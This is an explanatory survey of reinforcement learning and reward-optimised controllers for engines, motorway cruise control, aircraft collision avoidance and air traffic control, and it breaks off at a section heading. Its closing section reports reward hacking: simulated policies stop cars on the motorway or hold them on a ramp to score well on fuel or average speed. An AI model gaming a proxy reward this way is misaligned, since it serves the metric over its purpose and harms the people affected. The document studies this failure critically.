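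Before each cycle, the policy receives eight numbers, including the load, heat release and pressure rise of the previous cycle and the load required now. It then sets how long to inject petrol, how long to inject ethanol, and the valve timing that determines how much exhaust stays in the cylinder. A bad combination of settings can cause a misfire or a pressure rise steep enough to damage the engine. The researchers limited the pressure rise to 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, but nobody knew in advance which combinations would exceed that limit.

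They therefore mapped the limits before any learning began. For each load, a program started from settings known to be safe and moved outwards in small steps along fixed directions, for example towards more petrol with the same valve timing. When the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired, the program recorded how far it had moved and turned back. Because the engine behaves randomly, the program visited each limit repeatedly and averaged the distances. It also kept separate records for different states of the previous cycle.

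During learning, a monitor compares each action of the policy with these records. It finds the recorded directions nearest to the proposed action and calculates how far from the safe starting point the policy may go:

$$D_{\text{safe}}=0.15+\sum_l w_l D_l$$

D_l is the recorded limit along direction l, and its weight w_l is larger when that direction is closer to the proposed action and when the program has tested that limit more often. The 0.15 is a tolerance, on a scale where 1 is the end of the allowed range. Suppose the two directions that count have limits of 0.6 and 0.8 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is 0.65, so the policy may go as far as 0.80. If it proposes an action at a distance of 1.1, the monitor moves the action back along the same line to 0.80, and the policy receives a penalty that grows with the excess, here 0.30. The researchers chose this method, called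 nearest-neighbour monitoring, because it needs very little computing time.

The reward contained penalties for load error, unstable combustion, steep pressure rise, corrections by the monitor and low efficiency. Bedei and colleagues first tried the squared errors that are common in model predictive control, but these produced very strong training signals far from the target and very weak ones near it. They replaced them with a function that flattens out. For a load error of e bar, the reward is

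$$r=-1.5\tanh(3e^2)-0.1e^2$$

A load error of 0.1 bar adds a penalty of about 0.05, an error of 1 bar about 1.6, and an error of 2 bar only 1.9. With the same paper's settings, a pressure rise that exceeds the limit by 1 bar per degree adds about 1.5, about the same as a load error of 0.8 bar. A policy could therefore allow a dangerous pressure rise to improve load tracking. The monitor does not allow this trade-off, although its tolerance lets small violations through.

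Early in training, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the policy's actions in one group of similar cycles. This share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The total reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which is 1.1 hours of running, or about two hours with pauses. The preparatory measurements to find out what was safe had taken longer on the engine, at 68,000 cycles.

The researchers then compared the frozen policy with an existing controller, a neural network trained to calculate the settings that produce a given load. The policy's root-mean-square load error was 0.1374 bar, about 28% higher than the existing controller's 0.107 bar. However, the policy exceeded the pressure limit in 19 cycles, against 330 for the existing controller, and its efficiency was 30.2%, against 28.8%. The existing controller could not take the pressure limit into account, so these figures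 mainly show the value of including the limit in the objective. A comparison with a model predictive controller that enforced the limit would have been a harder test.

Timing was another hazard because the policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer that may not finish every calculation on time. Its output arrived within the 9 milliseconds allowed in over 99.9% of cycles, but that could still mean dozens of late outputs an hour. The monitor ran on a separate real-time computer and handled those cases.

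In a second experiment, the researchers set a target of half the energy from ethanol. The monitor had no records for this region, which they had not measured, so they switched the monitor off and relied on slower changes and less random variation in the actions. After 120,000 cycles the policy was close to the ethanol target, and violations of the pressure limit in the test runs had fallen from 159 to 4. Load error had risen from 0.139 to 0.237 bar, because the new ethanol term was heavily weighted and the policy could not satisfy every term at once.

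Bedei and colleagues conclude that engineers can switch the monitor off once a policy has learned safe behaviour under it. One successful run is weak evidence for this. Both experiments started from the same policy, yet it broke the limit 159 times in one test and 19 times in the other. The count evidently depends heavily on the test or the condition of the engine that day. Slow exploration makes a damaging action less likely but does not rule it out.

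### Leaving the limits to another controller

Bedei, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Control*, gave the policy much less authority. They worked on one cylinder of a 4.5-litre Cummins engine, modified to burn hydrogen with diesel. A model predictive controller (MPC) chose the injection settings for each cycle and kept them within limits. The policy could change only the MPC's load target. For instance, if the engine delivers 6.5 bar when the driver wants 7, the policy can raise the target to 7.5.

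To imitate worn injectors, the researchers lowered the fuel pressure from 1,000 to 800 bar. The MPC's model had no input for fuel pressure, so the controller kept injecting too little, and its load error was 0.57 bar. With the policy adjusting the target, the error fell 23%, to 0.44 bar, after 112,000 cycles of training. The reward counted only load error, since the MPC handled emissions, fuel use and safety.

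That is a modest gain for so much training. The researchers do not give the MPC's error before the pressure drop, so a reader can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the policy recovered. They also did not compare the policy with a conventional method that slowly raises the target while the load stays too low, which would correct a steady shortfall without learning.

The policy and the MPC did keep to their separate roles. In two parts of the test, the policy kept raising the target because the load was below the required level, but the MPC held the injection times at their limits and the load did not change. The researchers acknowledge that these limits depend on the MPC's model and may no longer be right for an engine that has aged.

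### Training on a model first

A policy can also do all its learning away from the engine. Sharma and colleagues recorded 85,000 cycles of the same type of hydrogen-diesel engine under random settings, and trained a neural network to predict load, NOx, soot and pressure rise from the injection settings. Its typical error on unseen data was under 4.6% for each of the four. They trained policies on this network, then ran them on the real engine without further learning. Each decision took 1 millisecond, a sixth of the time a comparable MPC needed.

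Sharma and colleagues used two training algorithms, and the resulting policies ran the simulated engine differently. For the same load, one burned more hydrogen and the other more diesel. They attribute the heavier diesel use to a higher tolerance for NOx during that policy's training. Both policies tracked the load well, so an engineer who checked only load tracking would have missed the difference in fuel.

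Earlier work at Aachen tested how well a policy for controlling the EGR valve of a 2-litre diesel engine transfers from simulated to real hardware. The researchers first trained policies in a simulation that included the ECU, then continued on a rig with a production ECU and real valves, where only the engine and the car were simulated. Starting from a policy trained in simulation cut the training time on the rig by a factor of 5.9. But the researchers had to readjust the parameters of the reward for the real hardware, because the reward that produced the intended behaviour with a simulated valve did not do so with a real one, even though the purpose was the same.

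*LExCI* (Badalian, Koch and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the software behind these experiments, reports that the learned policies reduced NOx by 5% and soot by 10% compared with the simulated ECU. Compared with the real ECU, they reduced NOx by 0.1% and soot by 5.8%. The production ECU may have performed better than the simulated one, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean that the policy got worse. Either way, the improvement over a controller that a carmaker had already calibrated was small, and for NOx it was practically nil.

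### Learning a map instead of running a network

Kampmeier and colleagues used RL to fill in a calibration map and then threw the policy away. Their method, residual RL, starts with an existing controller and lets the policy add a small correction:

$$\text{air target}=\text{value from the map}+\text{correction from the policy}$$

If the map gives 450 milligrams of air and the policy's correction is −30, the target becomes 420. After a round of training, the program calculates the policy's correction at every grid point of the map and adds it to the entry there. The next round starts from the new map. Storing the correction only at the grid points loses some precision, but the ECU never has to run a neural network.

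The researchers tried this on a production control unit connected to a simulated diesel car. They started with a deliberately poor map that hardly opened the EGR valves, and repeated a 431-second section of the official driving cycle 2,463 times. This took 295 hours of simulated driving, plus 116 hours of training computation. Over five rounds, NOx fell from between 3.5 and 4 grams per run to about 1 gram. The best policy scored −570.6 on the reward, less than 1% better than the carmaker's own calibration at −574.9. It emitted less NOx than that calibration but slightly more soot.

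The experiment therefore shows that RL can recover a map about as good as one made by experts, from a bad start and with little human work. Kampmeier and colleagues also claim that the method gives better calibrations in much less time, but in their comparison they describe the learned calibration as "not necessarily superior", and they did not time engineers doing the same job.

Small corrections keep each round close to a map that engineers know, but they do not limit the total change. After four rounds, the air target at part load had fallen to 60% of its initial value, so someone has to inspect the map between rounds. The training also left the entries for rarely visited speeds and loads almost unchanged, which prevents extreme values there but keeps those entries close to the poor starting map. A map tuned on part of an official test cycle may also do worse on the road. Volkswagen deliberately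 created this kind of gap between test and road in its diesel cars.

Garg and colleagues applied the same idea to a battery electric car, whose heating and cooling can use up to 40% of the battery's energy. The map sets a refrigerant temperature for each combination of outside temperature and humidity. On a test bench inside a climate chamber, their program tried different settings while the heat pump cooled the cabin. After each trial, it updated a statistical model of the pump's efficiency and chose an informative setting to try next, while a control barrier function kept the pump within its safety limits. The reward was a weighted sum of the efficiency and the error in air temperature. The settings it found came within 2% of the best possible efficiency at every point the researchers checked, and calibration took 69% less time than with the conventional method.

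The advantage of a finished map is that engineers can check it with existing procedures. They can plot it, look for steps and spikes, compare each entry with the old one and reject the ones that look wrong. The policy on the single-cylinder engine, by contrast, has about 4,900 adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular speed or load, so engineers cannot correct bad behavior at one operating point without affecting others.

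A map also has drawbacks. It usually has two inputs, where the single-cylinder policy had eight, and it does not adapt as the injectors wear, which was the problem the hybrid controller addressed. Learning inside the running unit could deal with wear, but it needs the reward while the car is in use, and the table above shows how little of that reward an ordinary car can measure. For a car that has to pass an emissions test and then run for fifteen years without an engineer present, the map looks like the better choice.

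### What is in production

The engines in these experiments ran on test benches or in simulation. Bedei and colleagues, writing about the single-cylinder engine, call applications of RL to real engines "exceedingly rare". Of the two others they mention, one adjusted the fuel injection within a range so narrow that it needed no safety mechanism, and the other controlled a diesel engine's turbocharger behind a safety layer. Kampmeier and colleagues expect maps to remain in use on the road because engineers can only partly interpret neural networks. They judge that their own map could be used in a prototype vehicle.

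Hardware is a further obstacle. Badalian and colleagues note that control units have to be cheap, withstand vibration and heat, and finish each calculation within a fixed time, and that many of them cannot run the standard RL software. Outside researchers also rarely get full access to a carmaker's control unit. Kampmeier and colleagues had to insert their corrections through a calibration variable and run the policy on a separate small computer.

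Production ECUs can adapt to a driver's habits or to injector wear using formulas that engineers wrote, so this kind of "learning" is not evidence that a car uses RL.

### Cruise control on Interstate 24

Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed, and adaptive cruise control also slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. Both follow rules that engineers wrote. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System*, trained a policy that chooses the gear and the driving torque to save fuel while following another vehicle. A filter replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one. In their car-following scenarios, the system avoided collisions during and after training, and it still saved fuel.

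The best-known road test aimed instead to save fuel for everybody on the motorway. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars come to a stop. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel each time the cars accelerate again. A car that leaves a larger gap and drives at a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, so the disturbance shrinks as it passes back, a property called string stability. Raphael Stern and colleagues had already shown this in 2018 with one controlled car among about twenty on a circular track, using a rule written by hand.

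CIRCLES, a consortium of universities, carmakers and public agencies, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. For one working week, 100 cars with modified cruise control drove among ordinary traffic in the morning rush hour. Kathy Jang and colleagues described the learned controller in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). They trained it in a simulator in which the controlled car followed speed records from real cars on the same motorway, with simulated human drivers behind it. The controller's main inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

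The reward penalised fuel use, hard acceleration, and gaps that were too small or too large. When fuel use dominated the reward, the simulated car learned to stop in the middle of the motorway, because a stationary car uses the least fuel. The researchers added minimum and maximum gaps to prevent this. They also counted the fuel used by the cars behind, so that the policy could not save fuel by making those cars use more.

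Training ended before the cars went on the road, so the policies did not change during driving. They adjusted the speed and gap settings of each car's own adaptive cruise control and did not operate the brakes or engine directly. The cruise control still followed the car ahead as the carmaker had designed it to, and a trained driver sat at the wheel and could take over at any time. A bad output from the policy could therefore make the car too slow or leave an awkward gap, but it could not directly make the car accelerate into the one in front.

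Cameras on poles along about four miles of the motorway recorded the surrounding traffic. From these recordings, the researchers estimated energy savings of 15 to 20% among vehicles close to the controlled cars. They present this as a trend rather than a precise measurement. They used a model to calculate energy use from each vehicle's recorded movements, and tracking so many vehicles by camera introduces errors. Traffic also varies from morning to morning, and there was no identical motorway without controlled cars to compare with.

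The estimate also does not apply to the whole road. If 2% of the vehicles were controlled and each one helped itself and the ten vehicles behind it, about 22% of the traffic would benefit. A saving of 15 to 20% for those vehicles would average 3 to 4% across all traffic. That would still be worthwhile for a software change, but the ordinary difference between two mornings could hide it.

Since the test, the team has published its methods and pointed out that the controller needs only the radar many new cars already have. Persuading private owners to use it may be harder than finding suitable cars. Other drivers are more likely to cut in when the gap ahead is larger, and most of the fuel savings go to the cars behind. An owner who gets tired of this can switch the system off, whereas the drivers in Nashville were there to keep it running.

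## Aircraft collision avoidance and air traffic control

American and European regulators have approved one reward-optimised controller for airliners, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft may be less than a minute from hitting theirs. It is the clearest case of a numerical reward shaping a safety-critical system in service. Air traffic control is a different job, in which people on the ground keep aircraft apart many minutes ahead. Learned controllers for that job are still confined to simulators.

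### From rules to costs

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that three layers protect airliners from colliding with each other. Airspace design and flight plans keep most routes apart, air traffic controllers separate the flights that remain close, and an onboard system acts if both fail. Since the 1990s that system has been TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, assumes the pilot responds after five seconds, and compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then issues the weakest instruction that still provides enough. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions.

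TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. Engineers found this hard to fix because changing one rule can alter the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. The designers of ACAS X instead assigned a penalty to each kind of bad outcome and had a computer work out the rules from those penalties.

They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has the states, actions and rewards of any RL problem, but the designer also supplies the probability of each possible next state. For vertical manoeuvres, the state in ACAS X consists of five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Using this time in place of the full horizontal geometry, which a climb or descent cannot change, keeps the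 problem small. The state must include the advisory already in force so that the reward function can penalise reversing it.

The actions are 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). One advisory, for example, is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A near collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one.

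The computer then calculates the expected cost of each action a in each state s:

$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The last term assumes that the system chooses the lowest-cost action from then on. The calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards one step at a time from the moment when the aircraft meet. At that moment, each state either is a near collision or is not.

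The designers supply the probabilities, so the computer does not need trial and error. ACAS X is therefore optimised for a reward but, strictly speaking, not trained by RL. Its policy is the best one for the model, except for errors caused by the coarse grid of states, so an engineer can look for the cause of bad behaviour in the model, the reward or the grid. Deep RL would avoid the grid, but Katz and colleagues call such techniques "often brittle". *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) addresses one source of this problem, the tuning of the reward.

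### How the cost of an alert delays a warning

Suppose the system receives a penalty of 1,000 for a near collision and A for an advisory. It can warn the pilot 40 or 30 seconds before the aircraft meet. In nine encounters out of ten, the intruder moves clear between those two times. In the tenth, it stays on course, and the risk of a near collision at the 30-second mark is 20% without an advisory and 2% with one. Warning at 40 seconds in every encounter would reduce the overall risk to 0.1%.

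Working backwards, the computer first evaluates the dangerous case at 30 seconds. Staying silent carries a penalty of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and issuing an advisory carries a penalty of A + 20, so the system issues one if A is below 180. In that case, the penalty for waiting at 40 seconds is 0.1 × (A + 20), while the penalty for issuing an advisory immediately is A + 1.

| Cost of an advisory | Cost of warning at 40 s | Cost of waiting | What the system does | Risk of a near collision |
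|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | Warns at 40 s every time | 0.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 3 | Warns at 30 s, in one encounter out of ten | 0.2% |
| 200 | 201 | 20 | Never warns | 2% |

Raising the cost from 1 to 10 removes nine alerts out of ten and delays the remaining one by ten seconds, but it doubles the risk. That could still be the right choice, because pilots who receive many needless alerts may stop trusting the system. No calculation can determine how many alerts a small reduction in risk is worth. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which engineers alternated between simulating the system and adjusting it.

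Minimising cost can also lead a system to withhold advisories when they seem needed. In a simplified version that Katz and colleagues plot, the system stays silent in some states just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would help any more and an advisory would only add to the cost. It also waits when two aircraft are at almost the same height but still some way apart, since the intruder will probably drift up or down, which will make the better direction clear.

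### The table in the aircraft

This computation produces a table of costs that does not change in flight. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how engineers load the table onto the aircraft, where the system only has to look up values and choose an action.

Sensors do not measure the state exactly, so ACAS X assigns probabilities to several possible states. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the intruder is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. If it is above, the penalty is 10 for descending and 60 for climbing. If it is below, the penalty is 80 for descending and 15 for climbing. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31 for descending and 46.5 for climbing, so ACAS X advises descending.

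Engineers have supplemented the table with hand-written penalties that discourage descents close to the ground and rule out advisories that would clash with those of the other aircraft. The table covers only one intruder. If there are several, the system looks up each one separately and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. This is sensible but no longer optimal in the sense of the original calculation.

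### Testing and approval

The engineers tested the table on a different model from the one used to compute it. According to Katz and colleagues, the engineers had fitted statistical models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States, and could use them to generate any number of realistic encounters. In these tests, a near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Such events are so rare that engineers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then correct the statistics to account for this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses RL to search for failures, which puts nobody at risk. It rewards a learning program for finding likely sequences of events that make the collision avoidance system fail.

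No set of simulations can cover every encounter, and flight tests found problems that simulation had missed. After flying 279 scripted encounters and then nine months of ordinary operations across the United States, the team had to change the logic for traffic alerts (the milder warnings that come before an advisory) and adjust the tracking software. European validation also included a model of how pilots really respond, alongside the response that the system expects (SESAR Joint Undertaking, *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note*, 2019).

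RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the system was adopted into international standards in November 2022 and approved for European airspace in March 2025, and that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. This replacement is probably at an early stage, since FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* describes proposed legislation that would press the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan for widespread adoption. Versions for other aircraft are less advanced. Reliable Robotics has flight-tested a system based on ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft with remote pilots, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

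ACAS Xa would not have prevented the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in January 2025. An FAA official told investigators that, like TCAS, it would have given only a traffic alert, because both systems suppress advisories at low height. He also said that ACAS Xr, a prototype for helicopters, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the accident. Engineers had set the height limit on advisories by hand, so optimising the table better would not have removed it. A House Armed Services Committee bill, the *ALERT Act* (2026), would require the FAA to study whether it can lower that limit.

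### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. Its horizontal logic has seven state variables and five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026)). With only ten values for each variable, a table would cover ten million states and hold fifty million entries, one for each advisory in each state. The prototype's table exceeded two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics.

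In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table. The best-known version consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they contain about 600,000 adjustable numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. But a network approximates the table, so it may recommend a different turn in some states. Checking millions of individual states can't rule this out, because the states between them remain unchecked.

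Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can check a property across a whole region of states at once. It searches the region for an input that violates the property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds for every state there. Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. If we know which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic. The 300 units in one network have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, too many to try, but Reluplex avoids most of them by fixing which case applies to a unit only when it has to.

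The researchers proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn within a specified region where the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property requires that, when vertical separation is large and a weak left turn is already in force, the network either continue that turn or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. Reluplex found a state in which it did neither. Some checks timed out, and faster programs such as ReluVal completed several of them a year later.

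Each of these proofs covers a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. This result applies to an early prototype, not to the approved tables for airliners, but it shows that a network can pass many checks on single decisions and still fail to prevent a collision. The single-decision proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds its numbers.

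### Formal analysis of the tables

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table in 2015. They first used a theorem prover to establish the positions in which an advisory is certain to keep two aircraft apart if the intruder flies straight and the pilot responds as expected. Then they compared these safe regions with the advisories in the table.

Such a region can be calculated from ordinary mechanics. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. If the advisory comes 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, the climbing aircraft gains about 336 feet in that time. If it comes 10 seconds before, the aircraft gains only 86 feet, less than the 100 feet needed to avoid a near collision. The theorem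 covers every combination of height, speed and advisory.

The researchers found cases in which the advisory in the version they examined conflicted with their theorem. Some conflict is expected because dynamic programming minimises an average cost and so allows a small risk in exchange for fewer alerts, as in the example above, while the theorem allows no risk under its assumptions. Engineers can still examine the specific encounter behind each conflict. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops the assumption that the intruder flies predictably and treats the encounter as a game against the intruder. It proves that a safe manoeuvre always exists under certain conditions, but not that the table will recommend it.

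### Learning to separate aircraft in a simulator

An air traffic controller manages a sector, a block of airspace that may contain a dozen or more aircraft, and assigns each one a heading, height and speed. Existing software predicts conflicts but does not suggest how to resolve them. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that no system in operation automates these decisions. The closest system, Eurocontrol's ARGOS, is a prototype built on hand-written rules.

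Marc Brittain and Peng Wei were among the first to apply deep RL to air traffic control. In BlueSky, an open-source simulator, their policy had to keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart where routes crossed or merged. They reported in 2019 that it resolved 99.97% of conflicts at crossings and all of them at merging points. That would still mean three failures in every 10,000 conflicts at crossings. The task was also much easier than real air traffic control. All the aircraft flew at the same height on fixed routes, and the policy could only change their speed.

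Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, criticise most of the research for simplifying the task. Many studies leave out climbs and descents, and many don't limit the number of instructions, although each one takes up radio time and a pilot's attention. A policy that turns an aircraft by 10 degrees three times may collect as much reward as one that turns it by 30 degrees once, but no human controller would split the turn that way.

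One method uses a reward penalty and a program outside the policy to reduce the number of instructions. The penalty on frequent instructions teaches the policy to issue small commands in short bursts. When the policy runs, the program merges each burst into one instruction, such as "turn left 30 degrees". In route navigation tests, a policy with five possible actions performed about as well as one with 37. The scenarios contained only one or two aircraft in an invented sector, so at most one pair could conflict, whereas fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs.

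### Project Bluebird

These researchers belong to Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control company), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project has built a detailed simulation of the airspace that London's en-route controllers manage. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that the project has produced five mature automated controllers, ranging from hand-written rules to RL.

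The simulation predicts descents better than the industry's standard model. For the Boeing 737-800, its typical error in the rate of descent is 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. But over two minutes, an error of 566 feet per minute would add up to more than the required 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so a controller has to allow for such errors.

In January and August 2025, instructors at NATS's training college assessed two of the automated controllers, Hawk and Falcon, on simulator exams for new trainees. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths while it runs, so neither is an RL policy. Each controlled traffic for three thirty-minute sessions.

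| Competency | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers read the instructors' comments and rewrote its rules, for example to detect conflicts earlier. The safety grades are the most useful result for anyone writing a reward. The assessors recorded no loss of separation by Falcon and noted that Hawk had also maintained separation. Both failed because trainees must also *ensure* separation, meaning that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. If two aircraft are on a collision course and the controller plans to turn one in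 three minutes, nothing has gone wrong yet, but a radio failure would be enough to cause an accident.

A reward that penalises only losses of separation would have given both systems the maximum safety score on these runs. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues find this kind of reward in an otherwise realistic earlier study. A better reward could depend on a simulation of what happens after each instruction if no others follow. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another Bluebird system that already runs this kind of check for the next 15 minutes.

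Instructors' grades could also serve as a reward, but instructors do not fully agree. When at least seven of them independently graded the same 19 sessions, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were at least as consistent when grading machines as when grading human trainees.

### Shadow trials and live use

Aerospace America reported that the Bluebird partners planned a shadow trial for 2026, in which the system would receive live data but nobody would act on its output. They do not appear to have published any results by early October. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* calls certified use of automated controllers "a significant long-term challenge". NATS already uses the simulation to help recruit trainee controllers.

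The FAA's SMART system, described as AI, went live in September 2026, starting in the airspace around Washington. It cost $875 million and combines weather, flight plans and other data to suggest changes to routes and schedules. Human controllers still separate the aircraft, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it, and that the tool is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety. The accounts of the launch mention no learned reward. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), a congressman whose district includes one of the airports objects that the FAA is using his constituents as "guinea pigs". The controllers' union had no part in the design or testing and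 would not comment on the effects.

### What a controller that keeps learning would lose

Regulators could accept ACAS X largely because its table is frozen, so test results stay valid. The system improves with experience, but slowly. Researchers and regulators collect the radio messages that each advisory automatically triggers, and engineers can then change the logic, test it again and distribute a new table. A sector controller that learned continuously would change its behavior without being retested first.

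The controller would also have very few collisions to learn from. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one in 650 million flight hours for jet airliners, which fly some 75 million hours a year. At that rate, there would be one collision worldwide every eight or nine years. The controller would have to learn from something more common, such as losses of separation, and the Bluebird exams show how much that measure can miss.

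A reward-driven system for air traffic control would also have many more choices than ACAS X, which chooses among 17 options using five quantities, for an encounter that lasts about a minute. If a sector contains 15 aircraft and each can receive any of 36 headings or 20 heights, there are 840 possible single instructions, and their effects can last for half an hour. No table could hold all the combinations of positions and speeds, and freezing the policy would not solve this problem.

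A human could still carry out the decisions, as pilots do with ACAS X, but this is less protection than it seems. A pilot has about five seconds to respond and no time to check the advisory. Procedures require pilots to follow it even when a controller's instruction contradicts it. Such a contradiction led to the 2002 collision over Überlingen. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article that promotes new cockpit equipment, cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. Sector control involves planning several minutes ahead, so a human would have more time to reject a bad instruction. But they would need to understand the plan behind it, and plans would be harder to recognise if the policy changed from week to week.

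## How a controller can earn its reward and fail its purpose

Anyone watching the simulation could see that the car had stopped in the middle of Interstate 24 to save fuel. Reward hacking is harder to notice when traffic looks normal, the score improves and the harm falls on a few people who barely affect the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how reward hacking happens by training policies on rewards they had deliberately made slightly wrong.

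### Four flawed rewards for a motorway

Pan and colleagues ran their traffic experiments in Flow, a simulator in which a learned policy controls some of the cars and a standard formula for human driving controls the rest. The simulated humans go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets the car's acceleration.

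The researchers used a straight motorway that cars join from a ramp and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. One to four controlled cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones go through the bottleneck. The true objective was short journeys with little acceleration. They trained policies on four proxies for it and then calculated how well each did on the true objective.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" distinguishes three kinds of error in proxy rewards. A proxy with the wrong weights gives one of the right quantities too much or too little importance. A proxy with an "ontological" error replaces one quantity with another that seems to mean the same thing. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the system, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

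| Proxy reward | Error | Did the true objective get worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Uses average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

The policy's behavior changed suddenly as the researchers made its neural network larger. With average speed as the reward, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the controlled cars on the ramp and leave them there.

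### Why stopping a car raises the average speed

Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, it travels at 20 metres per second and the others slow to 25. If the policy holds it on the ramp, the others travel at 30. The average speeds are

$$\frac{19\times25+20}{20}=24.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{19\times30+0}{20}=28.5$$

Holding the car raises the average speed by 15%. Over 3 kilometres, however, merging gives 19 drivers a journey of 120 seconds and one driver a journey of 150, an average of 121.5 seconds. If the policy holds the ramp car, 19 drivers take 100 seconds each and the last driver's time keeps growing. Once that driver has waited ten minutes, the average is at least

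$$\frac{19\times100+600}{20}=125\text{ seconds}$$

and the car is still on the ramp.

The two measures conflict because a car's speed cannot fall below zero, while its journey time has no upper limit. A stopped car therefore lowers the average speed by only a limited amount, however long it waits. At the speeds in this example, holding the ramp cars raises the average speed whenever they make up less than a fifth of the traffic.

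Using journey time as the reward would not necessarily solve the problem. In the example, holding the car gives a longer average journey than merging only if the held car's journey lasts more than 530 seconds. If each simulation run stops after five minutes and counts only the time until then, the held car adds 300 seconds, the average is 110 seconds, and holding the car looks like an improvement. A training run that is too short can therefore introduce an error of scope into an otherwise correct reward.

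### Larger networks and finer control

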